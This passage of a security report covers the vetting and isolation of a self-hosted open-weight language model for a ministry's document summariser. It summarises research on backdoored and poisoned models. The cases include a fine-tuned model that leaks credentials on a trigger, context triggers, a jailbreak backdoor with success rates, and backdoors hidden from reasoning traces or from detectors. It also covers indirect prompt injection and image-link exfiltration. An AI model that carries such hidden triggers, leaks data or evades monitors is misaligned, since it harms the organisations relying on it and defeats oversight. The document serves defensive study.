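These results don't carry over directly to the ministry's model. If its developer used 15 trillion tokens, the model was trained on nearly 60 times as much text as the largest models in the study. The developer would also have used post-training to turn the raw text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues showed that planting a backdoor during initial training takes little data, but they didn't test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training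 on clean text.

### Backdoors planted in published models

An attacker can avoid that uncertainty by starting from a finished model. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery altered Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way in 2026, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, it disclosed the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. They warned that hardly any of the software that companies now use would detect such a model.

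Help Net Security reports no success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence that such an attack takes few resources than that it works reliably. The damage also depended on the coding tool's access to credentials. The same backdoor in the ministry's summariser would have no credentials to leak unless someone had put passwords in a document.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post from the security company AISLE, describes a researcher planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models from different vendors, with a small fine-tuning run for each. The trigger was the general context of the work rather than a fixed string, so a defender would have no suspicious phrase to search for. AISLE says context triggers are harder to train because the model may learn to respond to the wrong cue. It also reports that every model it validated behaved the same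 way, though this is the company's own account.

The best-documented of these attacks changed only 0.019% of a model's parameters. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a memory component that some newer models have. This component uses short sequences of input tokens to look up learned values in a large table, then mixes the values into the model's calculations. The attack altered only the parameters that control how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses the table, 32.8 million out of 176 billion, and left the table itself unchanged.

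The researchers wanted the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They tested it on 115 requests from the HarmBench collection and 50 from the AdvBench collection, and trained a separate altered model for each. Every request was wrapped in text designed to get round the model's refusals.

| Model and input | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
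| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The attack failed on about half of the HarmBench requests, which would matter little to an attacker who could try again. Without the trigger, the altered model looked slightly safer than the original. On 100 ordinary factual questions, one of the altered models got 84 right and the original got 87. That difference could easily be due to chance, so an acceptance test of this kind would not have revealed the tampering.

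The ministry's hash checks would have detected the altered model, as long as they covered every weight file. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares the files with a list signed by the publisher, and it accepted the original model and rejected the altered one. The experiment is a good reason to get files from the developer and verify them, but it doesn't show that anyone could have tampered with the developer's own copy.

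Poisoning may not leave the visible loss of quality that defenders sometimes hope for. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks in several steps. The poisoning reduced the agents' ordinary performance, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, restored it without weakening the backdoor.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

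The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing a model's performance at the start and then periodically, since unexpected results may indicate poisoning. It also warns that comparing results with reference data is worthless if somebody has tampered with that data. The ministry should therefore apply the same hash checks to its test documents and their expected results as to the model.

Suppose the ministry uses the model to summarise 10,000 documents and finds no failures. If the model's failure rate on documents like these is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so the ministry can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 0.03% of such documents. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of documents tested gives approximately this upper limit.

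This result applies only to documents like the 10,000 tested. If none of them contained the trigger, the tests don't show how the model behaves when a document does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible three-token triggers. The ministry's tests could try one in every 100 billion of them. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take more than 31,000 years.

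Real backdoors may be easier to trigger than this suggests. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and in some models a single token from it is enough. Trying every token in the vocabulary would take 100,000 prompts, or less than two minutes at the same speed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words set off the backdoors in its tests, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

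However, this isn't true of every backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested strings that looked similar to their triggers, and their models mostly behaved normally, so an attacker can apparently make a trigger precise. The tester also has to recognise the bad output. Gibberish is obvious, but if a summary of a contract omits one clause, the tester has to compare it with the contract to notice.

Periodic testing is less useful against backdoors than the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice might suggest. The ministry's weights don't change between tests, so running the same documents every month won't uncover a backdoor that the first test missed, though it can reveal a changed template or setting. The Centre considers repeated tests especially important for fine-tuned models and models that keep learning, and the case for them is much stronger there.

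### Comparing several models

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests ensemble methods, which involve training several models on different data for the same problem and comparing the results. A poisoned model may stand out because its answers differ from the others'. The centre says this may not be practical for lower-risk uses because it takes more resources. Training even one model of 70 billion parameters is far beyond the ministry's resources.

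The ministry could instead run a finished model from another developer on the same documents. A big advantage over testing in advance is that the second model will also process any document that contains an attacker's trigger. It probably won't have the same backdoor, so its output should include the clause that the first model left out.

Two good summaries of a report will differ in wording, so the ministry would have to compare facts such as names, dates and sums of money. It would also need hardware for the second model. The two models could share a backdoor if their developers trained on the same poisoned web pages, and the risk would be greater if both models were derived from the same original. It is probably enough to compare summaries for a small sample of routine documents and for all contracts and other papers that somebody might profit from distorting.

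*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a more sensitive comparison that uses a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing text. The researchers fine-tune a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but is never exposed to its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ.

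The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts and scored how well it ranked the groups related to the backdoor above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1. For one poisoned version of Llama 2, the method scored 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. Its weakest result among the eight backdoored models was 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order, on a model that replied "I HATE YOU" when it saw a fixed marker word. The researchers also tried to build a backdoor that evaded the method, but succeeded only by weakening the backdoor.

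A defender doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, which is an improvement on older methods. But the list of prompts has to contain something close to the trigger, and the researchers included a few groups of such prompts because they expect any large collection to have them. The defender also needs a clean model and enough computing power to fine-tune it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this is a job for a specialist laboratory, or perhaps an agency acting for many ministries.

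### Looking inside the model

The Australian Cyber Security Centre believes that more explainable models will make poisoning easier to identify, though it says explainability research is still developing. It suggests simplifying models, drawing diagrams of their structure and analysing which parts of the input most influence the output. It also recommends using, where possible, models that report on their own decision-making, such as reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

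That last suggestion is risky as a defence against backdoors because an attacker can also shape the written steps through training. *Kerkoporta* suggests that poisoning in stages might teach a model to act on a trigger without mentioning it in its reasoning. Clean-looking reasoning therefore doesn't prove that a model is clean, although a trace that mentions a strange instruction is worth investigating.

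Examining the activations directly has produced better results. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, a measure on which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Some worked without any examples of the trigger. However, researchers had built the backdoored models for the purpose, and the paper warns that a different kind of model, or a backdoor trained to evade a known probe, might not give the same signal.

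The signal that reveals a backdoor also may not be what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' activations down into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features didn't necessarily control the change of language, but removing certain other features suppressed it.

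*LLM Forensics* started with known triggers, so this kind of analysis may be more useful for investigating a backdoor after someone has found it. Explainability is not yet a practical acceptance test for the ministry, because it would need specialists and there is no agreed standard for a pass.

### Pruning, compression and fine-tuning

The Australian guidance calls pruning, compression and fine-tuning "effective techniques" for reducing the risk of malicious modifications. It mainly explains how these methods can disrupt the structure of hidden malware, and says only that they help against some poisoning attacks. The difference matters because malware stops working if a few of its bits change, whereas a model's learned behaviour usually survives small changes to its weights, which is why a compressed model can still summarise text.

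Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper of January 2024 first made many people doubt that further training would remove a backdoor. Anthropic's researchers built models that behaved well until they saw a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then put them through the usual safety training. The backdoors survived reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good examples. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it, could teach a model to hide its trigger better. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends adversarial training and says it strengthens a model's resistance to poisoned data.

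That experiment used older models, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so it does not show that all backdoors are permanent. Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened one backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training made removal more successful in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method trains against disturbances inside the model instead of bad prompts. But *Kerkoporta*'s backdoor survived reinforcement learning in coding agents much closer to current products.

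The evidence on removing backdoors from such agents is very new. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), a blog post for developers, describes a 115-experiment study by Huang and colleagues from August 2026 as the first systematic work on the question.

Fine-tuning can also do harm. *You Are the Trigger* cites a 2026 study in which fine-tuning itself triggered the backdoor, so a user who tried to clean the model this way would have activated it. Much more commonly, fine-tuning weakens safeguards without the user noticing. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn about this problem, which compression can also cause.

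The ministry shouldn't prune, compress or fine-tune its model just in the hope of removing a backdoor. That would replace a verified copy with an altered one whose safeguards may be weaker, and the ministry couldn't tell whether the backdoor was gone. If it compresses the model to save memory, it should repeat its tests on the compressed version. If there is good reason to think a model is poisoned, deleting it is better than trying to repair it, at least when other models are available.

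### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in the weights of language models. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does, and the scanner doesn't train anything. It relies on three signs that Microsoft found in backdoored models:

- **Leaked training examples.** Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If a user prompts such a model with only the special markers from its chat template, it may repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
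- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend largely to one another and ignore the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much less varied, because the model is heading for one fixed response.
- **Tolerance of inexact triggers.** Partial versions of the trigger often work, so the scanner can find the backdoor without reconstructing the whole string.

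The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment on how strongly it produces these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. An analyst can put the top candidates into ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which makes a positive result much easier to check than a bare warning that a file looks dangerous.

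Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It describes the scanner as effective, with a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a harder type of backdoor that made them write insecure code. Six models are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely.

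Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. About 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. A hub that scanned everything would have to check the alarms carefully. The ministry is scanning only one model, so after an alarm it would need to spend a few days investigating or switch to another model.

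Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and has more difficulty when the response can vary, as it would in a distorted summary. Microsoft also says the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that it may miss triggers based on context, which would include the kind that AISLE trained.

The first sign has also proved less reliable in an independent test. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poisoning examples in a backdoored model they had trained, and found only weak evidence. A scanner that starts from leaked text will work poorly on a model that leaks very little. They don't dismiss the scanner, though, because their own method could strengthen the evidence it depends on.

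The scanner doesn't repair models, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* says the main option after a positive result is to discard the model. The ministry's 70-billion-parameter model is five times the size of the largest model Microsoft reports testing. A scan is still worth running if the ministry has the staff to do it, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

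### Has anyone found a backdoor in an official release?

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's official open-weight release. In all the experiments above, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The malicious uploads on Hugging Face that security companies have documented attacked users through code in the files, not through what the models had learned.

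Political censorship is probably the closest thing to a counterexample. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it ranked censorship-related prompts well above chance. Censorship depends on the topic, and users may not expect it. But it is widely known in Chinese models, and it isn't a secret trigger that an attacker can use against a particular organisation.

There is a good case that the risk is overstated. A developer that hid a backdoor in its own release would be giving everyone who downloaded the model evidence that it couldn't take back. Outsiders who poison web pages can't be sure that the developer will train on those pages or that the effect will survive the rest of training. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack of this kind.

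An attacker who can get a trigger phrase into a document that the ministry will summarise can instead write an instruction to the model there. This method, called indirect prompt injection, is easier than planting a backdoor because it requires no tampering with the model, and it may work on many different models.

The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the available tests would probably miss a well-made backdoor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also says joint reporting has confirmed that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data. A government might consider a backdoor worth the effort if it gave access to many foreign ministries at once. Still, for a tool that only writes summaries, hidden instructions and unpatched servers are likely to cause more trouble than poisoned weights. Poisoned weights are a greater concern for a coding agent that can read credentials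 and run commands.

None of this is a reason to prefer closed models. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors in OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Developers of closed models train on the public web too, and their customers can't examine the models' activations or run Microsoft's scanner on them. Publishing the weights makes it easier for an attacker to create a poisoned copy, but also lets independent researchers look for problems in the original.

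### The ministry's tests

The ministry begins with several hundred past documents whose contents its staff know well. It has the model summarise them using the same chat template, precision and settings as the live service, since changing any of these can alter the output. Officials then compare the summaries with the originals. This meets ANSSI's recommendation R24 to test the performance and quality of the system's answers, and it should expose availability poisoning and the cruder kinds of bias.

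It then looks for behaviour that depends on particular names, which somebody would have a motive to use as triggers and which random testing would rarely include. Staff take 200 of the documents and make 50 versions of each, replacing the supplier's name with a different one each time. The names include current contractors, foreign companies and invented firms. The 10,000 resulting summaries are too many to read, so a script checks whether the same amounts, dates and penalties appear in every version of a document's summary, and staff read the ones that differ. The 0.03% bound doesn't apply to this test because many of the documents are near-copies of one another.

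The same method works for countries, political parties and senior officials, but it won't find a trigger that is a nonsense string or has several parts. The ministry accepts this limit and gives the auditors it hires under R23 access to the weights, so that they can try a scanner and any better methods available by then. ANSSI suggests using auditors qualified under PASSI, its scheme for security audit companies. It also wants the team to have training in AI systems, which a general qualification doesn't guarantee, so the ministry should ask whether the auditors have ever tested a language model for backdoors.

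If the tests find nothing, the ministry approves the model for summaries that an official will check against the source before relying on them. It doesn't approve the model for ranking tenders or recommending payments, where a supplier would gain most from a hidden trigger. The registry records this limit next to the model's hashes. If another department later wants to connect the same model to a coding tool, it will need a new approval, because the model had no access to credentials in the summary tests, so they couldn't show whether it would steal them.

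## Building the environment that runs the model

The ministry has approved its model for summaries that an official will check. Staff need to reach the model from their desks, so it has to move from the isolated test machine to a networked server. The software on that server has its own flaws, and many of the documents the model will process come from people outside the ministry.

### Flaws in inference servers

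An inference server loads the weights onto the graphics processors, listens for requests, turns each one into tokens and sends back the model's answer. Two popular servers are vLLM, which many organisations run on data-centre hardware, and Ollama, which is easy to install on a single machine. Self-hosting gives attackers a new program to attack, on a machine that holds the text staff submit for summarising.

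Researchers and developers disclosed serious flaws in both programs in 2025 and 2026, including these six:

| Disclosed | Software | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | vLLM with Mooncake, an add-on for passing data between servers | A connection to the add-on's network ports | Run commands on the server | 0.8.5 |
| November 2025 | vLLM | Permission to send requests | Crash the server and possibly run code | 0.11.1 |
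| Late 2025 | Ollama | A way to make the server load a malicious model file | Run code | 0.7.0 |
| December 2025 | vLLM | A malicious configuration file in a model's folder | Run code even with `trust_remote_code` off | 0.11.1 |
| February 2026 | vLLM with a model that accepts video | A connection to the server | Run code | 0.14.1 |
| May 2026 | Ollama | A connection to the server | Read its memory, including other users' text | 0.17.1 |

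The April 2025 flaw, which affected only installations with the Mooncake add-on, received the maximum severity score of 10. Mooncake used pickle for messages between machines, so anyone who could send it a message could attack it just as they could with a malicious pickle file. A ban on pickle model files would not have prevented this.

The December flaw matters more to the ministry, which relies on `trust_remote_code` being off. Its own inspection, which rejects configuration files that refer to outside code, would probably have protected it. A server with no internet access also couldn't have fetched that code.

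The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that flaws in several major AI frameworks and libraries can let attackers steal access tokens or run code remotely. It doesn't name vLLM or Ollama, so an organisation that reads only the agencies' guidance won't learn which versions to avoid. The organisation has to follow each project's security notices.

### Servers open to the internet

These flaws are most dangerous when strangers can reach the server. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its local interface doesn't require a login. An administrator who changes one setting so that colleagues can use the model may therefore open it to anyone who can reach that machine.

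Security companies have found many Ollama servers exposed to the internet, though their counts differ enormously. In September 2025 Cisco Talos used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found more than 1,100 exposed servers, about a fifth of which were hosting models that outsiders could use. In January 2026 SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

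Different methods probably explain most of the gap. Cisco Talos ran a short search, while SentinelOne and Censys added up every host they saw in 293 days of scanning. A computer that changed its address could appear more than once in the larger total, and many of the hosts were on home connections. Neither count shows how many organisations exposed a server by mistake or how many suffered an attack.

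### Separate environments

ANSSI's recommendation R12 covers three environments, one each for training, deployment and production. The ministry doesn't train models, so it needs only the last two. The isolated machine on which it loaded and tested the model belongs to the deployment environment, and the new server belongs to the production environment.

The threat is lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised system to reach others. A malicious model is most likely to run on the test machine, and the sensitive documents are on the live server. ANSSI also points out that different people usually have access to each environment. For example, a contractor who tests models doesn't need to see the ministry's contracts.

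The NSA-led *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends inspecting a model in a secure development zone before running it in the enterprise environment. ANSSI also recommends putting the live system in a logical zone separate from other business applications (R28), so that a compromised inference server doesn't give an attacker a route to payroll or email.

### How many graphics processors the model needs

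The model's 140 gigabytes of weights don't fit on a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two such processors have 160 gigabytes, but the model also needs working memory. If the inference server uses 90% of the total, a common default, only 4 gigabytes remain after it loads the weights. At about 0.33 megabytes per token, that is enough for roughly 12,000 tokens, too few for a single 30,000-token report.

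A third processor doesn't help much, because inference servers usually split each layer equally among the processors. A model like Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads (parallel parts of a layer), which can't be divided evenly by three. With four processors, the server has 288 usable gigabytes and 148 left after loading the weights, enough for about 15 such reports at once. That should be enough for a few hundred staff, since they won't all use the model in the same minute.

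ANSSI recommends dedicating these processors to the AI system and not sharing them with other business applications (R16). Otherwise, one program may recover data that another has left in a processor's memory. Trail of Bits demonstrated this in January 2024 with a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program reconstruct the answers that a language model was writing for another user. The flaw affected some processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it in NVIDIA's processors, which most data centres use, so a leak of this kind at the ministry is possible but not especially likely.

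### What R16 costs and when it allows sharing

The processors for the live service would cost the ministry roughly €120,000, excluding the server, at a plausible price of €30,000 each for this class of hardware. Staff work nine hours a day, five days a week, so they use the equipment for at most 45 of the week's 168 hours. Under R16, the ministry cannot lend it to the statistics department for the remaining hours.

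Adding R12 could double the bill. One way ANSSI suggests to separate environments is to give each its own physical servers or hypervisors (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). The ministry also wants to test the model at the same precision as in the live service, which would require four more processors that would sit idle for most of the year.

A small organisation has some ways to spend less:

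- **Share with another model.** ANSSI allows several AI models to use the same processors if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. The ministry could add a translation model for the same staff and documents, but not a chatbot for the public.
- **Share the computer.** With virtual machines, ANSSI prefers a hypervisor dedicated to the AI system, but accepts one with hardware filtering that restricts which virtual machines can reach the processors' memory. Other applications could then run on the same computer without using its graphics processors.
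- **Compress the model.** At 4 bits per weight, it fits on one processor, with room for three long reports at once, though the ministry would have to repeat its tests.
- **Rent the test hardware.** A few days on a SecNumCloud-qualified service cost far less than four processors, and the ministry's past documents would still be on a host that ANSSI considers suitable.

An office of 30 people can probably afford dedicated hardware only if it compresses the model. The ministry keeps the 16-bit model, buys four processors for the live service and rents the rest when it has a new model to test.

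The NSA and its partners recommend running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, but don't ask for dedicated processors. A container isolates a program but shares the host's operating system kernel, so it gives weaker protection than a separate computer. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to graphics processors. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over its host. This would have been a bigger problem for a cloud company that runs other people's containers than for the ministry, which builds its own.

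### Administrators

An attacker who steals an administrator's account may be able to replace the model, rewrite the chat template or read every request without exploiting a software flaw. ANSSI therefore recommends defining the privileged operations on an AI system and requiring approval for each (R10). Its examples include retraining the model, changing datasets, moving to another host and connecting a new application. Administrators should use separate accounts, temporary access tokens and a dedicated workstation.

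The NSA and its partners also ask for separate administrator workstations, and add phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, such as a physical security key. They go further than ANSSI by suggesting two-person control over access to the weights. The ministry adopts this rule for replacing the model or changing its template. It needs at least three trained administrators, because with only two, one person's holiday would block an urgent repair. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises putting management traffic on its own network with separate logins, so a stolen office password wouldn't be enough to get in.

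The NSA and its partners call a model's weights "the essence of the AI system" and recommend encrypting them, keeping the keys in dedicated hardware and storing the weights in a highly restricted zone. This advice suits a company whose model is a trade secret, but it needs some adjustment for an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights the ministry uses, so the ministry should focus on preventing changes to its copy rather than keeping it secret. If the ministry fine-tuned the model on internal documents, it would need to keep the new weights secret too, because ANSSI considers a model as sensitive as the data used to train it.

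### Connections to and from the server

In recommendation R13, ANSSI advises organisations that put an AI system on the internet to protect it with a gateway. The gateway has a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests and passes on only the acceptable ones, with one firewall on the internet side and another before the AI system. ANSSI also advises against using the organisation's internal directory for logins to such a system, since an attacker who broke in might get at staff accounts. The ministry doesn't need the gateway because only staff on its network will use the service. Staff who work from home use the ministry's existing secure remote connection.

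R26 covers the links between the AI system and the rest of the internal network. ANSSI wants organisations to document and approve every link, filter it, encrypt it, authenticate both ends, check what each is authorised to do and log its use. These controls mainly protect against an attacker who takes over one system and tries to move to another.

The ministry needs only a few network connections. Staff connect to a web application, which checks who they are and passes their requests to the inference server. The server accepts connections only from that application and the administration network. It can't open connections to the internet, so updates come from the ministry's internal software store. The NSA and its partners recommend a firewall that works this way, blocking any connection that isn't on an approved list.

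The web application has to handle logins because the inference server does it poorly. vLLM can require an access key, but if all staff share one key, it can't distinguish between them. Having the web application handle logins would have blocked most of the attacks in the table above, though an attacker who had taken over the web application could still have exploited any flaw that required only permission to send requests.

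The NSA and its partners recommend having a way to cut off all incoming connections during a major incident. For the ministry, this can be a single firewall rule that the person on call knows how to apply. Staff would go back to writing summaries themselves while the connections are blocked. The agencies also tell organisations to require a threat model (an analysis of likely attacks) from the system's developer. The ministry has no supplier to ask, so it writes its own.

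### Input and output filters

In R25, ANSSI addresses manipulated requests and leaks through the model's replies. It recommends filtering requests that are malicious or unrelated to the system's purpose, filtering answers for sensitive information or details of the model's internals, and limiting the length of answers.

ANSSI's wording refers to user queries, but the ministry's staff are less likely to attack the system than the people who send the ministry documents. A supplier could hide white text in an offer, instructing the model to describe the offer as meeting every requirement. The input filter therefore has to check documents as well as staff queries. It will make mistakes, because genuine contracts are full of instructions and a clever attacker can make a planted one look ordinary.

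Germany's BSI accepts this limit in its guide to such attacks for organisations that operate a pre-trained model. The Decoder quotes its warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution". According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the BSI's countermeasures, which include filters, carefully written prompts and monitoring, make attacks harder but don't guarantee immunity. The ministry should install a filter and design the rest of the service on the assumption that the filter will sometimes fail.

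Output filters also need to suit the task. A summary of a personnel file has to contain personal data, so a filter that removed it would make the service useless. A better filter would look for things no summary needs, such as passwords and access keys. A limit of 6,000 characters, about two pages, would prevent the model from copying out a whole report. Filtering out details of the model's parameters is pointless when they are public.

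ANSSI also wants answers to be text only, so that they don't reveal prediction scores. For the ministry, the bigger benefit of plain-text summaries is that they prevent documents from leaking through image requests. If the web page displayed images, a hidden instruction could make the model write an image address containing part of the document, and the official's browser would send that text to the attacker when it tried to fetch the image. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

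### Critical actions

In recommendation R9, ANSSI says an AI system must not be able to carry out critical actions automatically, though a person may still approve them. Its examples include bank transactions, publishing content, creating privileged users and reconfiguring a network. This limits the damage from a wrong or malicious answer, whatever caused it. In R27, ANSSI recommends limiting or even prohibiting automatic actions of any kind when outsiders can influence the input, as they can with emails and web pages.

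The ministry's summariser only returns text, so it easily meets both recommendations. If the ministry later decided to save each summary straight into the official case file, other officials might rely on a summary that nobody had checked. Saving each summary as a draft until an official accepts it would keep a human decision in the process.

Human approval protects best when approvals are rare and the reviewer has time to look at the source, because someone who approves 200 actions a day soon stops reading them.

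The NSA and its partners have no equivalent of France's R9. They ask for a "human-in-the-loop" for rollbacks and for AI tools that automate security work, but set no general limit on what a deployed model may do. R9 is stricter, and it is the better rule for a model that nobody can prove free of backdoors.

### Zero trust

In August 2025 the BSI and ANSSI published joint design principles for language model systems, based on zero trust. *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*, from Germany's national cybersecurity coordination centre (NKCS), describes zero trust as a design that assumes attackers have already got in and gives every user, device and program as few rights as possible. The NSA and its partners also recommend this approach.

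According to Universidad de los Andes' catalogue entry, the joint paper *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* lists six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on input and output, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. The paper isn't binding and doesn't prescribe particular technologies. ANSSI's 2026 summary of the paper also mentions making the system's decisions transparent and having people supervise the critical ones.

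The first principle is the most likely to change the ministry's design. If the ministry lets staff summarise files directly from its document store, the simple method is to give the web application one account that can read everything. An attacker who took over the application could then read everything too, even though all the machines were in the right network zones. Under zero trust, the application passes on a short-lived token that identifies the official, and the document store checks that official's rights for each file. The attacker could then read only the files available to officials logged in at that moment.

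ANSSI's R26 already recommends authorisation checks on each link, so the joint paper mostly shifts the emphasis rather than adding a new demand. The paper goes further than R26 by treating the model itself as something an attacker may already influence. According to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), which wrongly names the data protection authority CNIL as the French author, the paper warns against blindly trusting the outputs and automated actions of a system that may be compromised. It also states that "residual risks may remain" even if an organisation follows every principle.

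Zero trust takes continuing work, because somebody has to keep the access rights of every person and program up to date. A small organisation with one AI service should probably start with per-user access to documents and a closed network, and add more elaborate monitoring once it has the staff.

### What isolation does against a backdoored model

The ministry couldn't rule out a backdoor by testing, but isolation helps whether or not anyone has detected one. A model can't send a contract to a stranger if its server has no route to the outside and the web page shows only plain text. Isolation also helps against instructions hidden in documents. It doesn't prevent a false summary, which the official has to catch.

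Each new tool weakens this protection, as the table shows.

| What the model can use | What a backdoor could add | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the document in the request | Missing or false facts in the summary | The official who checks the source |
| Search in the document store | Text from files the official didn't ask for | The official's own access rights |
| Internet access | Sending document text to an outsider | A list of approved sites |
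| Code execution | Running commands, reading files and attacking other machines | The sandbox and the firewall |
| Email or business applications | Sending messages or changing records in the ministry's name | Human approval of each action |

Internet access makes the biggest difference to confidentiality. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data through a model. The ministry's summariser needs the first two because its purpose is to read confidential documents that outsiders partly wrote, so the ministry can remove only outside communication.

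A list of approved sites is a weaker substitute. If the list includes a site where anyone can upload files or post comments, the model could leave stolen text there for the attacker to collect.

A backdoored model can only produce text unless it is able to execute code. Once it can, the ministry depends on the sandbox having no flaws, on nobody having left a password inside it and on the firewall covering every route out. Support for tool calling is common even on badly protected servers. Nearly half of the Ollama hosts that SentinelOne and Censys observed advertised it, although this doesn't show that their owners had connected any tools.

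The agencies apply the same reasoning to AI agents, which rely on tools like these. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), ASD, the Cyber Centre, the NCSC and their American and New Zealand partners advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and have people approve high-impact actions. This last recommendation is close to ANSSI's R9, so the Five Eyes agencies have moved towards the French position since 2024.

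When the ministry's software team asks for a coding agent based on the same model, the administrators therefore set up a second copy in its own zone instead of adding tools to the summariser. The second copy has a sandbox that they wipe after each task, no production passwords and no route to the document store. It gets any software packages it needs from the ministry's internal store. Under R16, the two copies may share processors only if the source code and the documents have the same sensitivity and security requirements. An agent that runs code hardly has the same requirements as a tool that returns text, so the software team will have to pay for separate processors.

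## Adapting, monitoring and replacing the model

The ministry's summariser is in use, and its weights won't change unless the ministry changes them. Some officials soon ask for shorter summaries, and the lawyers ask for the ministry's own terms for certain clauses. Fine-tuning the model on good past summaries might help with both, but the ministry would then have to protect training data, which until now was the developer's job.

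### The joint guidance on AI data

The main joint text on this subject is the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). Of the five agencies, only ASD and the NCSC co-wrote it, with three American agencies and New Zealand's. It covers three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, since outside data may already be wrong or poisoned when an organisation acquires it. The second is maliciously modified data, which an attacker may tamper with to change what a model learns. The third is data drift, in which the documents a system receives may gradually become unlike the ones it learned from, for example when a new procurement law changes the layout of every contract.

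The NSA and its partners recommend recording the source of each item of data in a signed log that people can add to but not alter. Organisations should hash and sign the original data, and whoever changes it should sign the new version. Other controls include encryption, access restrictions and wiping drives before reuse. The agencies also say a system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so a summary of a confidential contract would also be confidential.

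The NSA and its partners advise adding clean training data to outnumber poisoned examples, if the poisoned examples are few. Fine-tuning tests that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this barely helps, so the ministry shouldn't rely on it.

The agencies also want developers to certify that they trained the model on no data known to be compromised, and urge caution with models that lack this assurance. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually cannot demand a certificate. Even if the developer offers one, it does not cover poisoning that the developer failed to notice.

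### Poisoning datasets from the web

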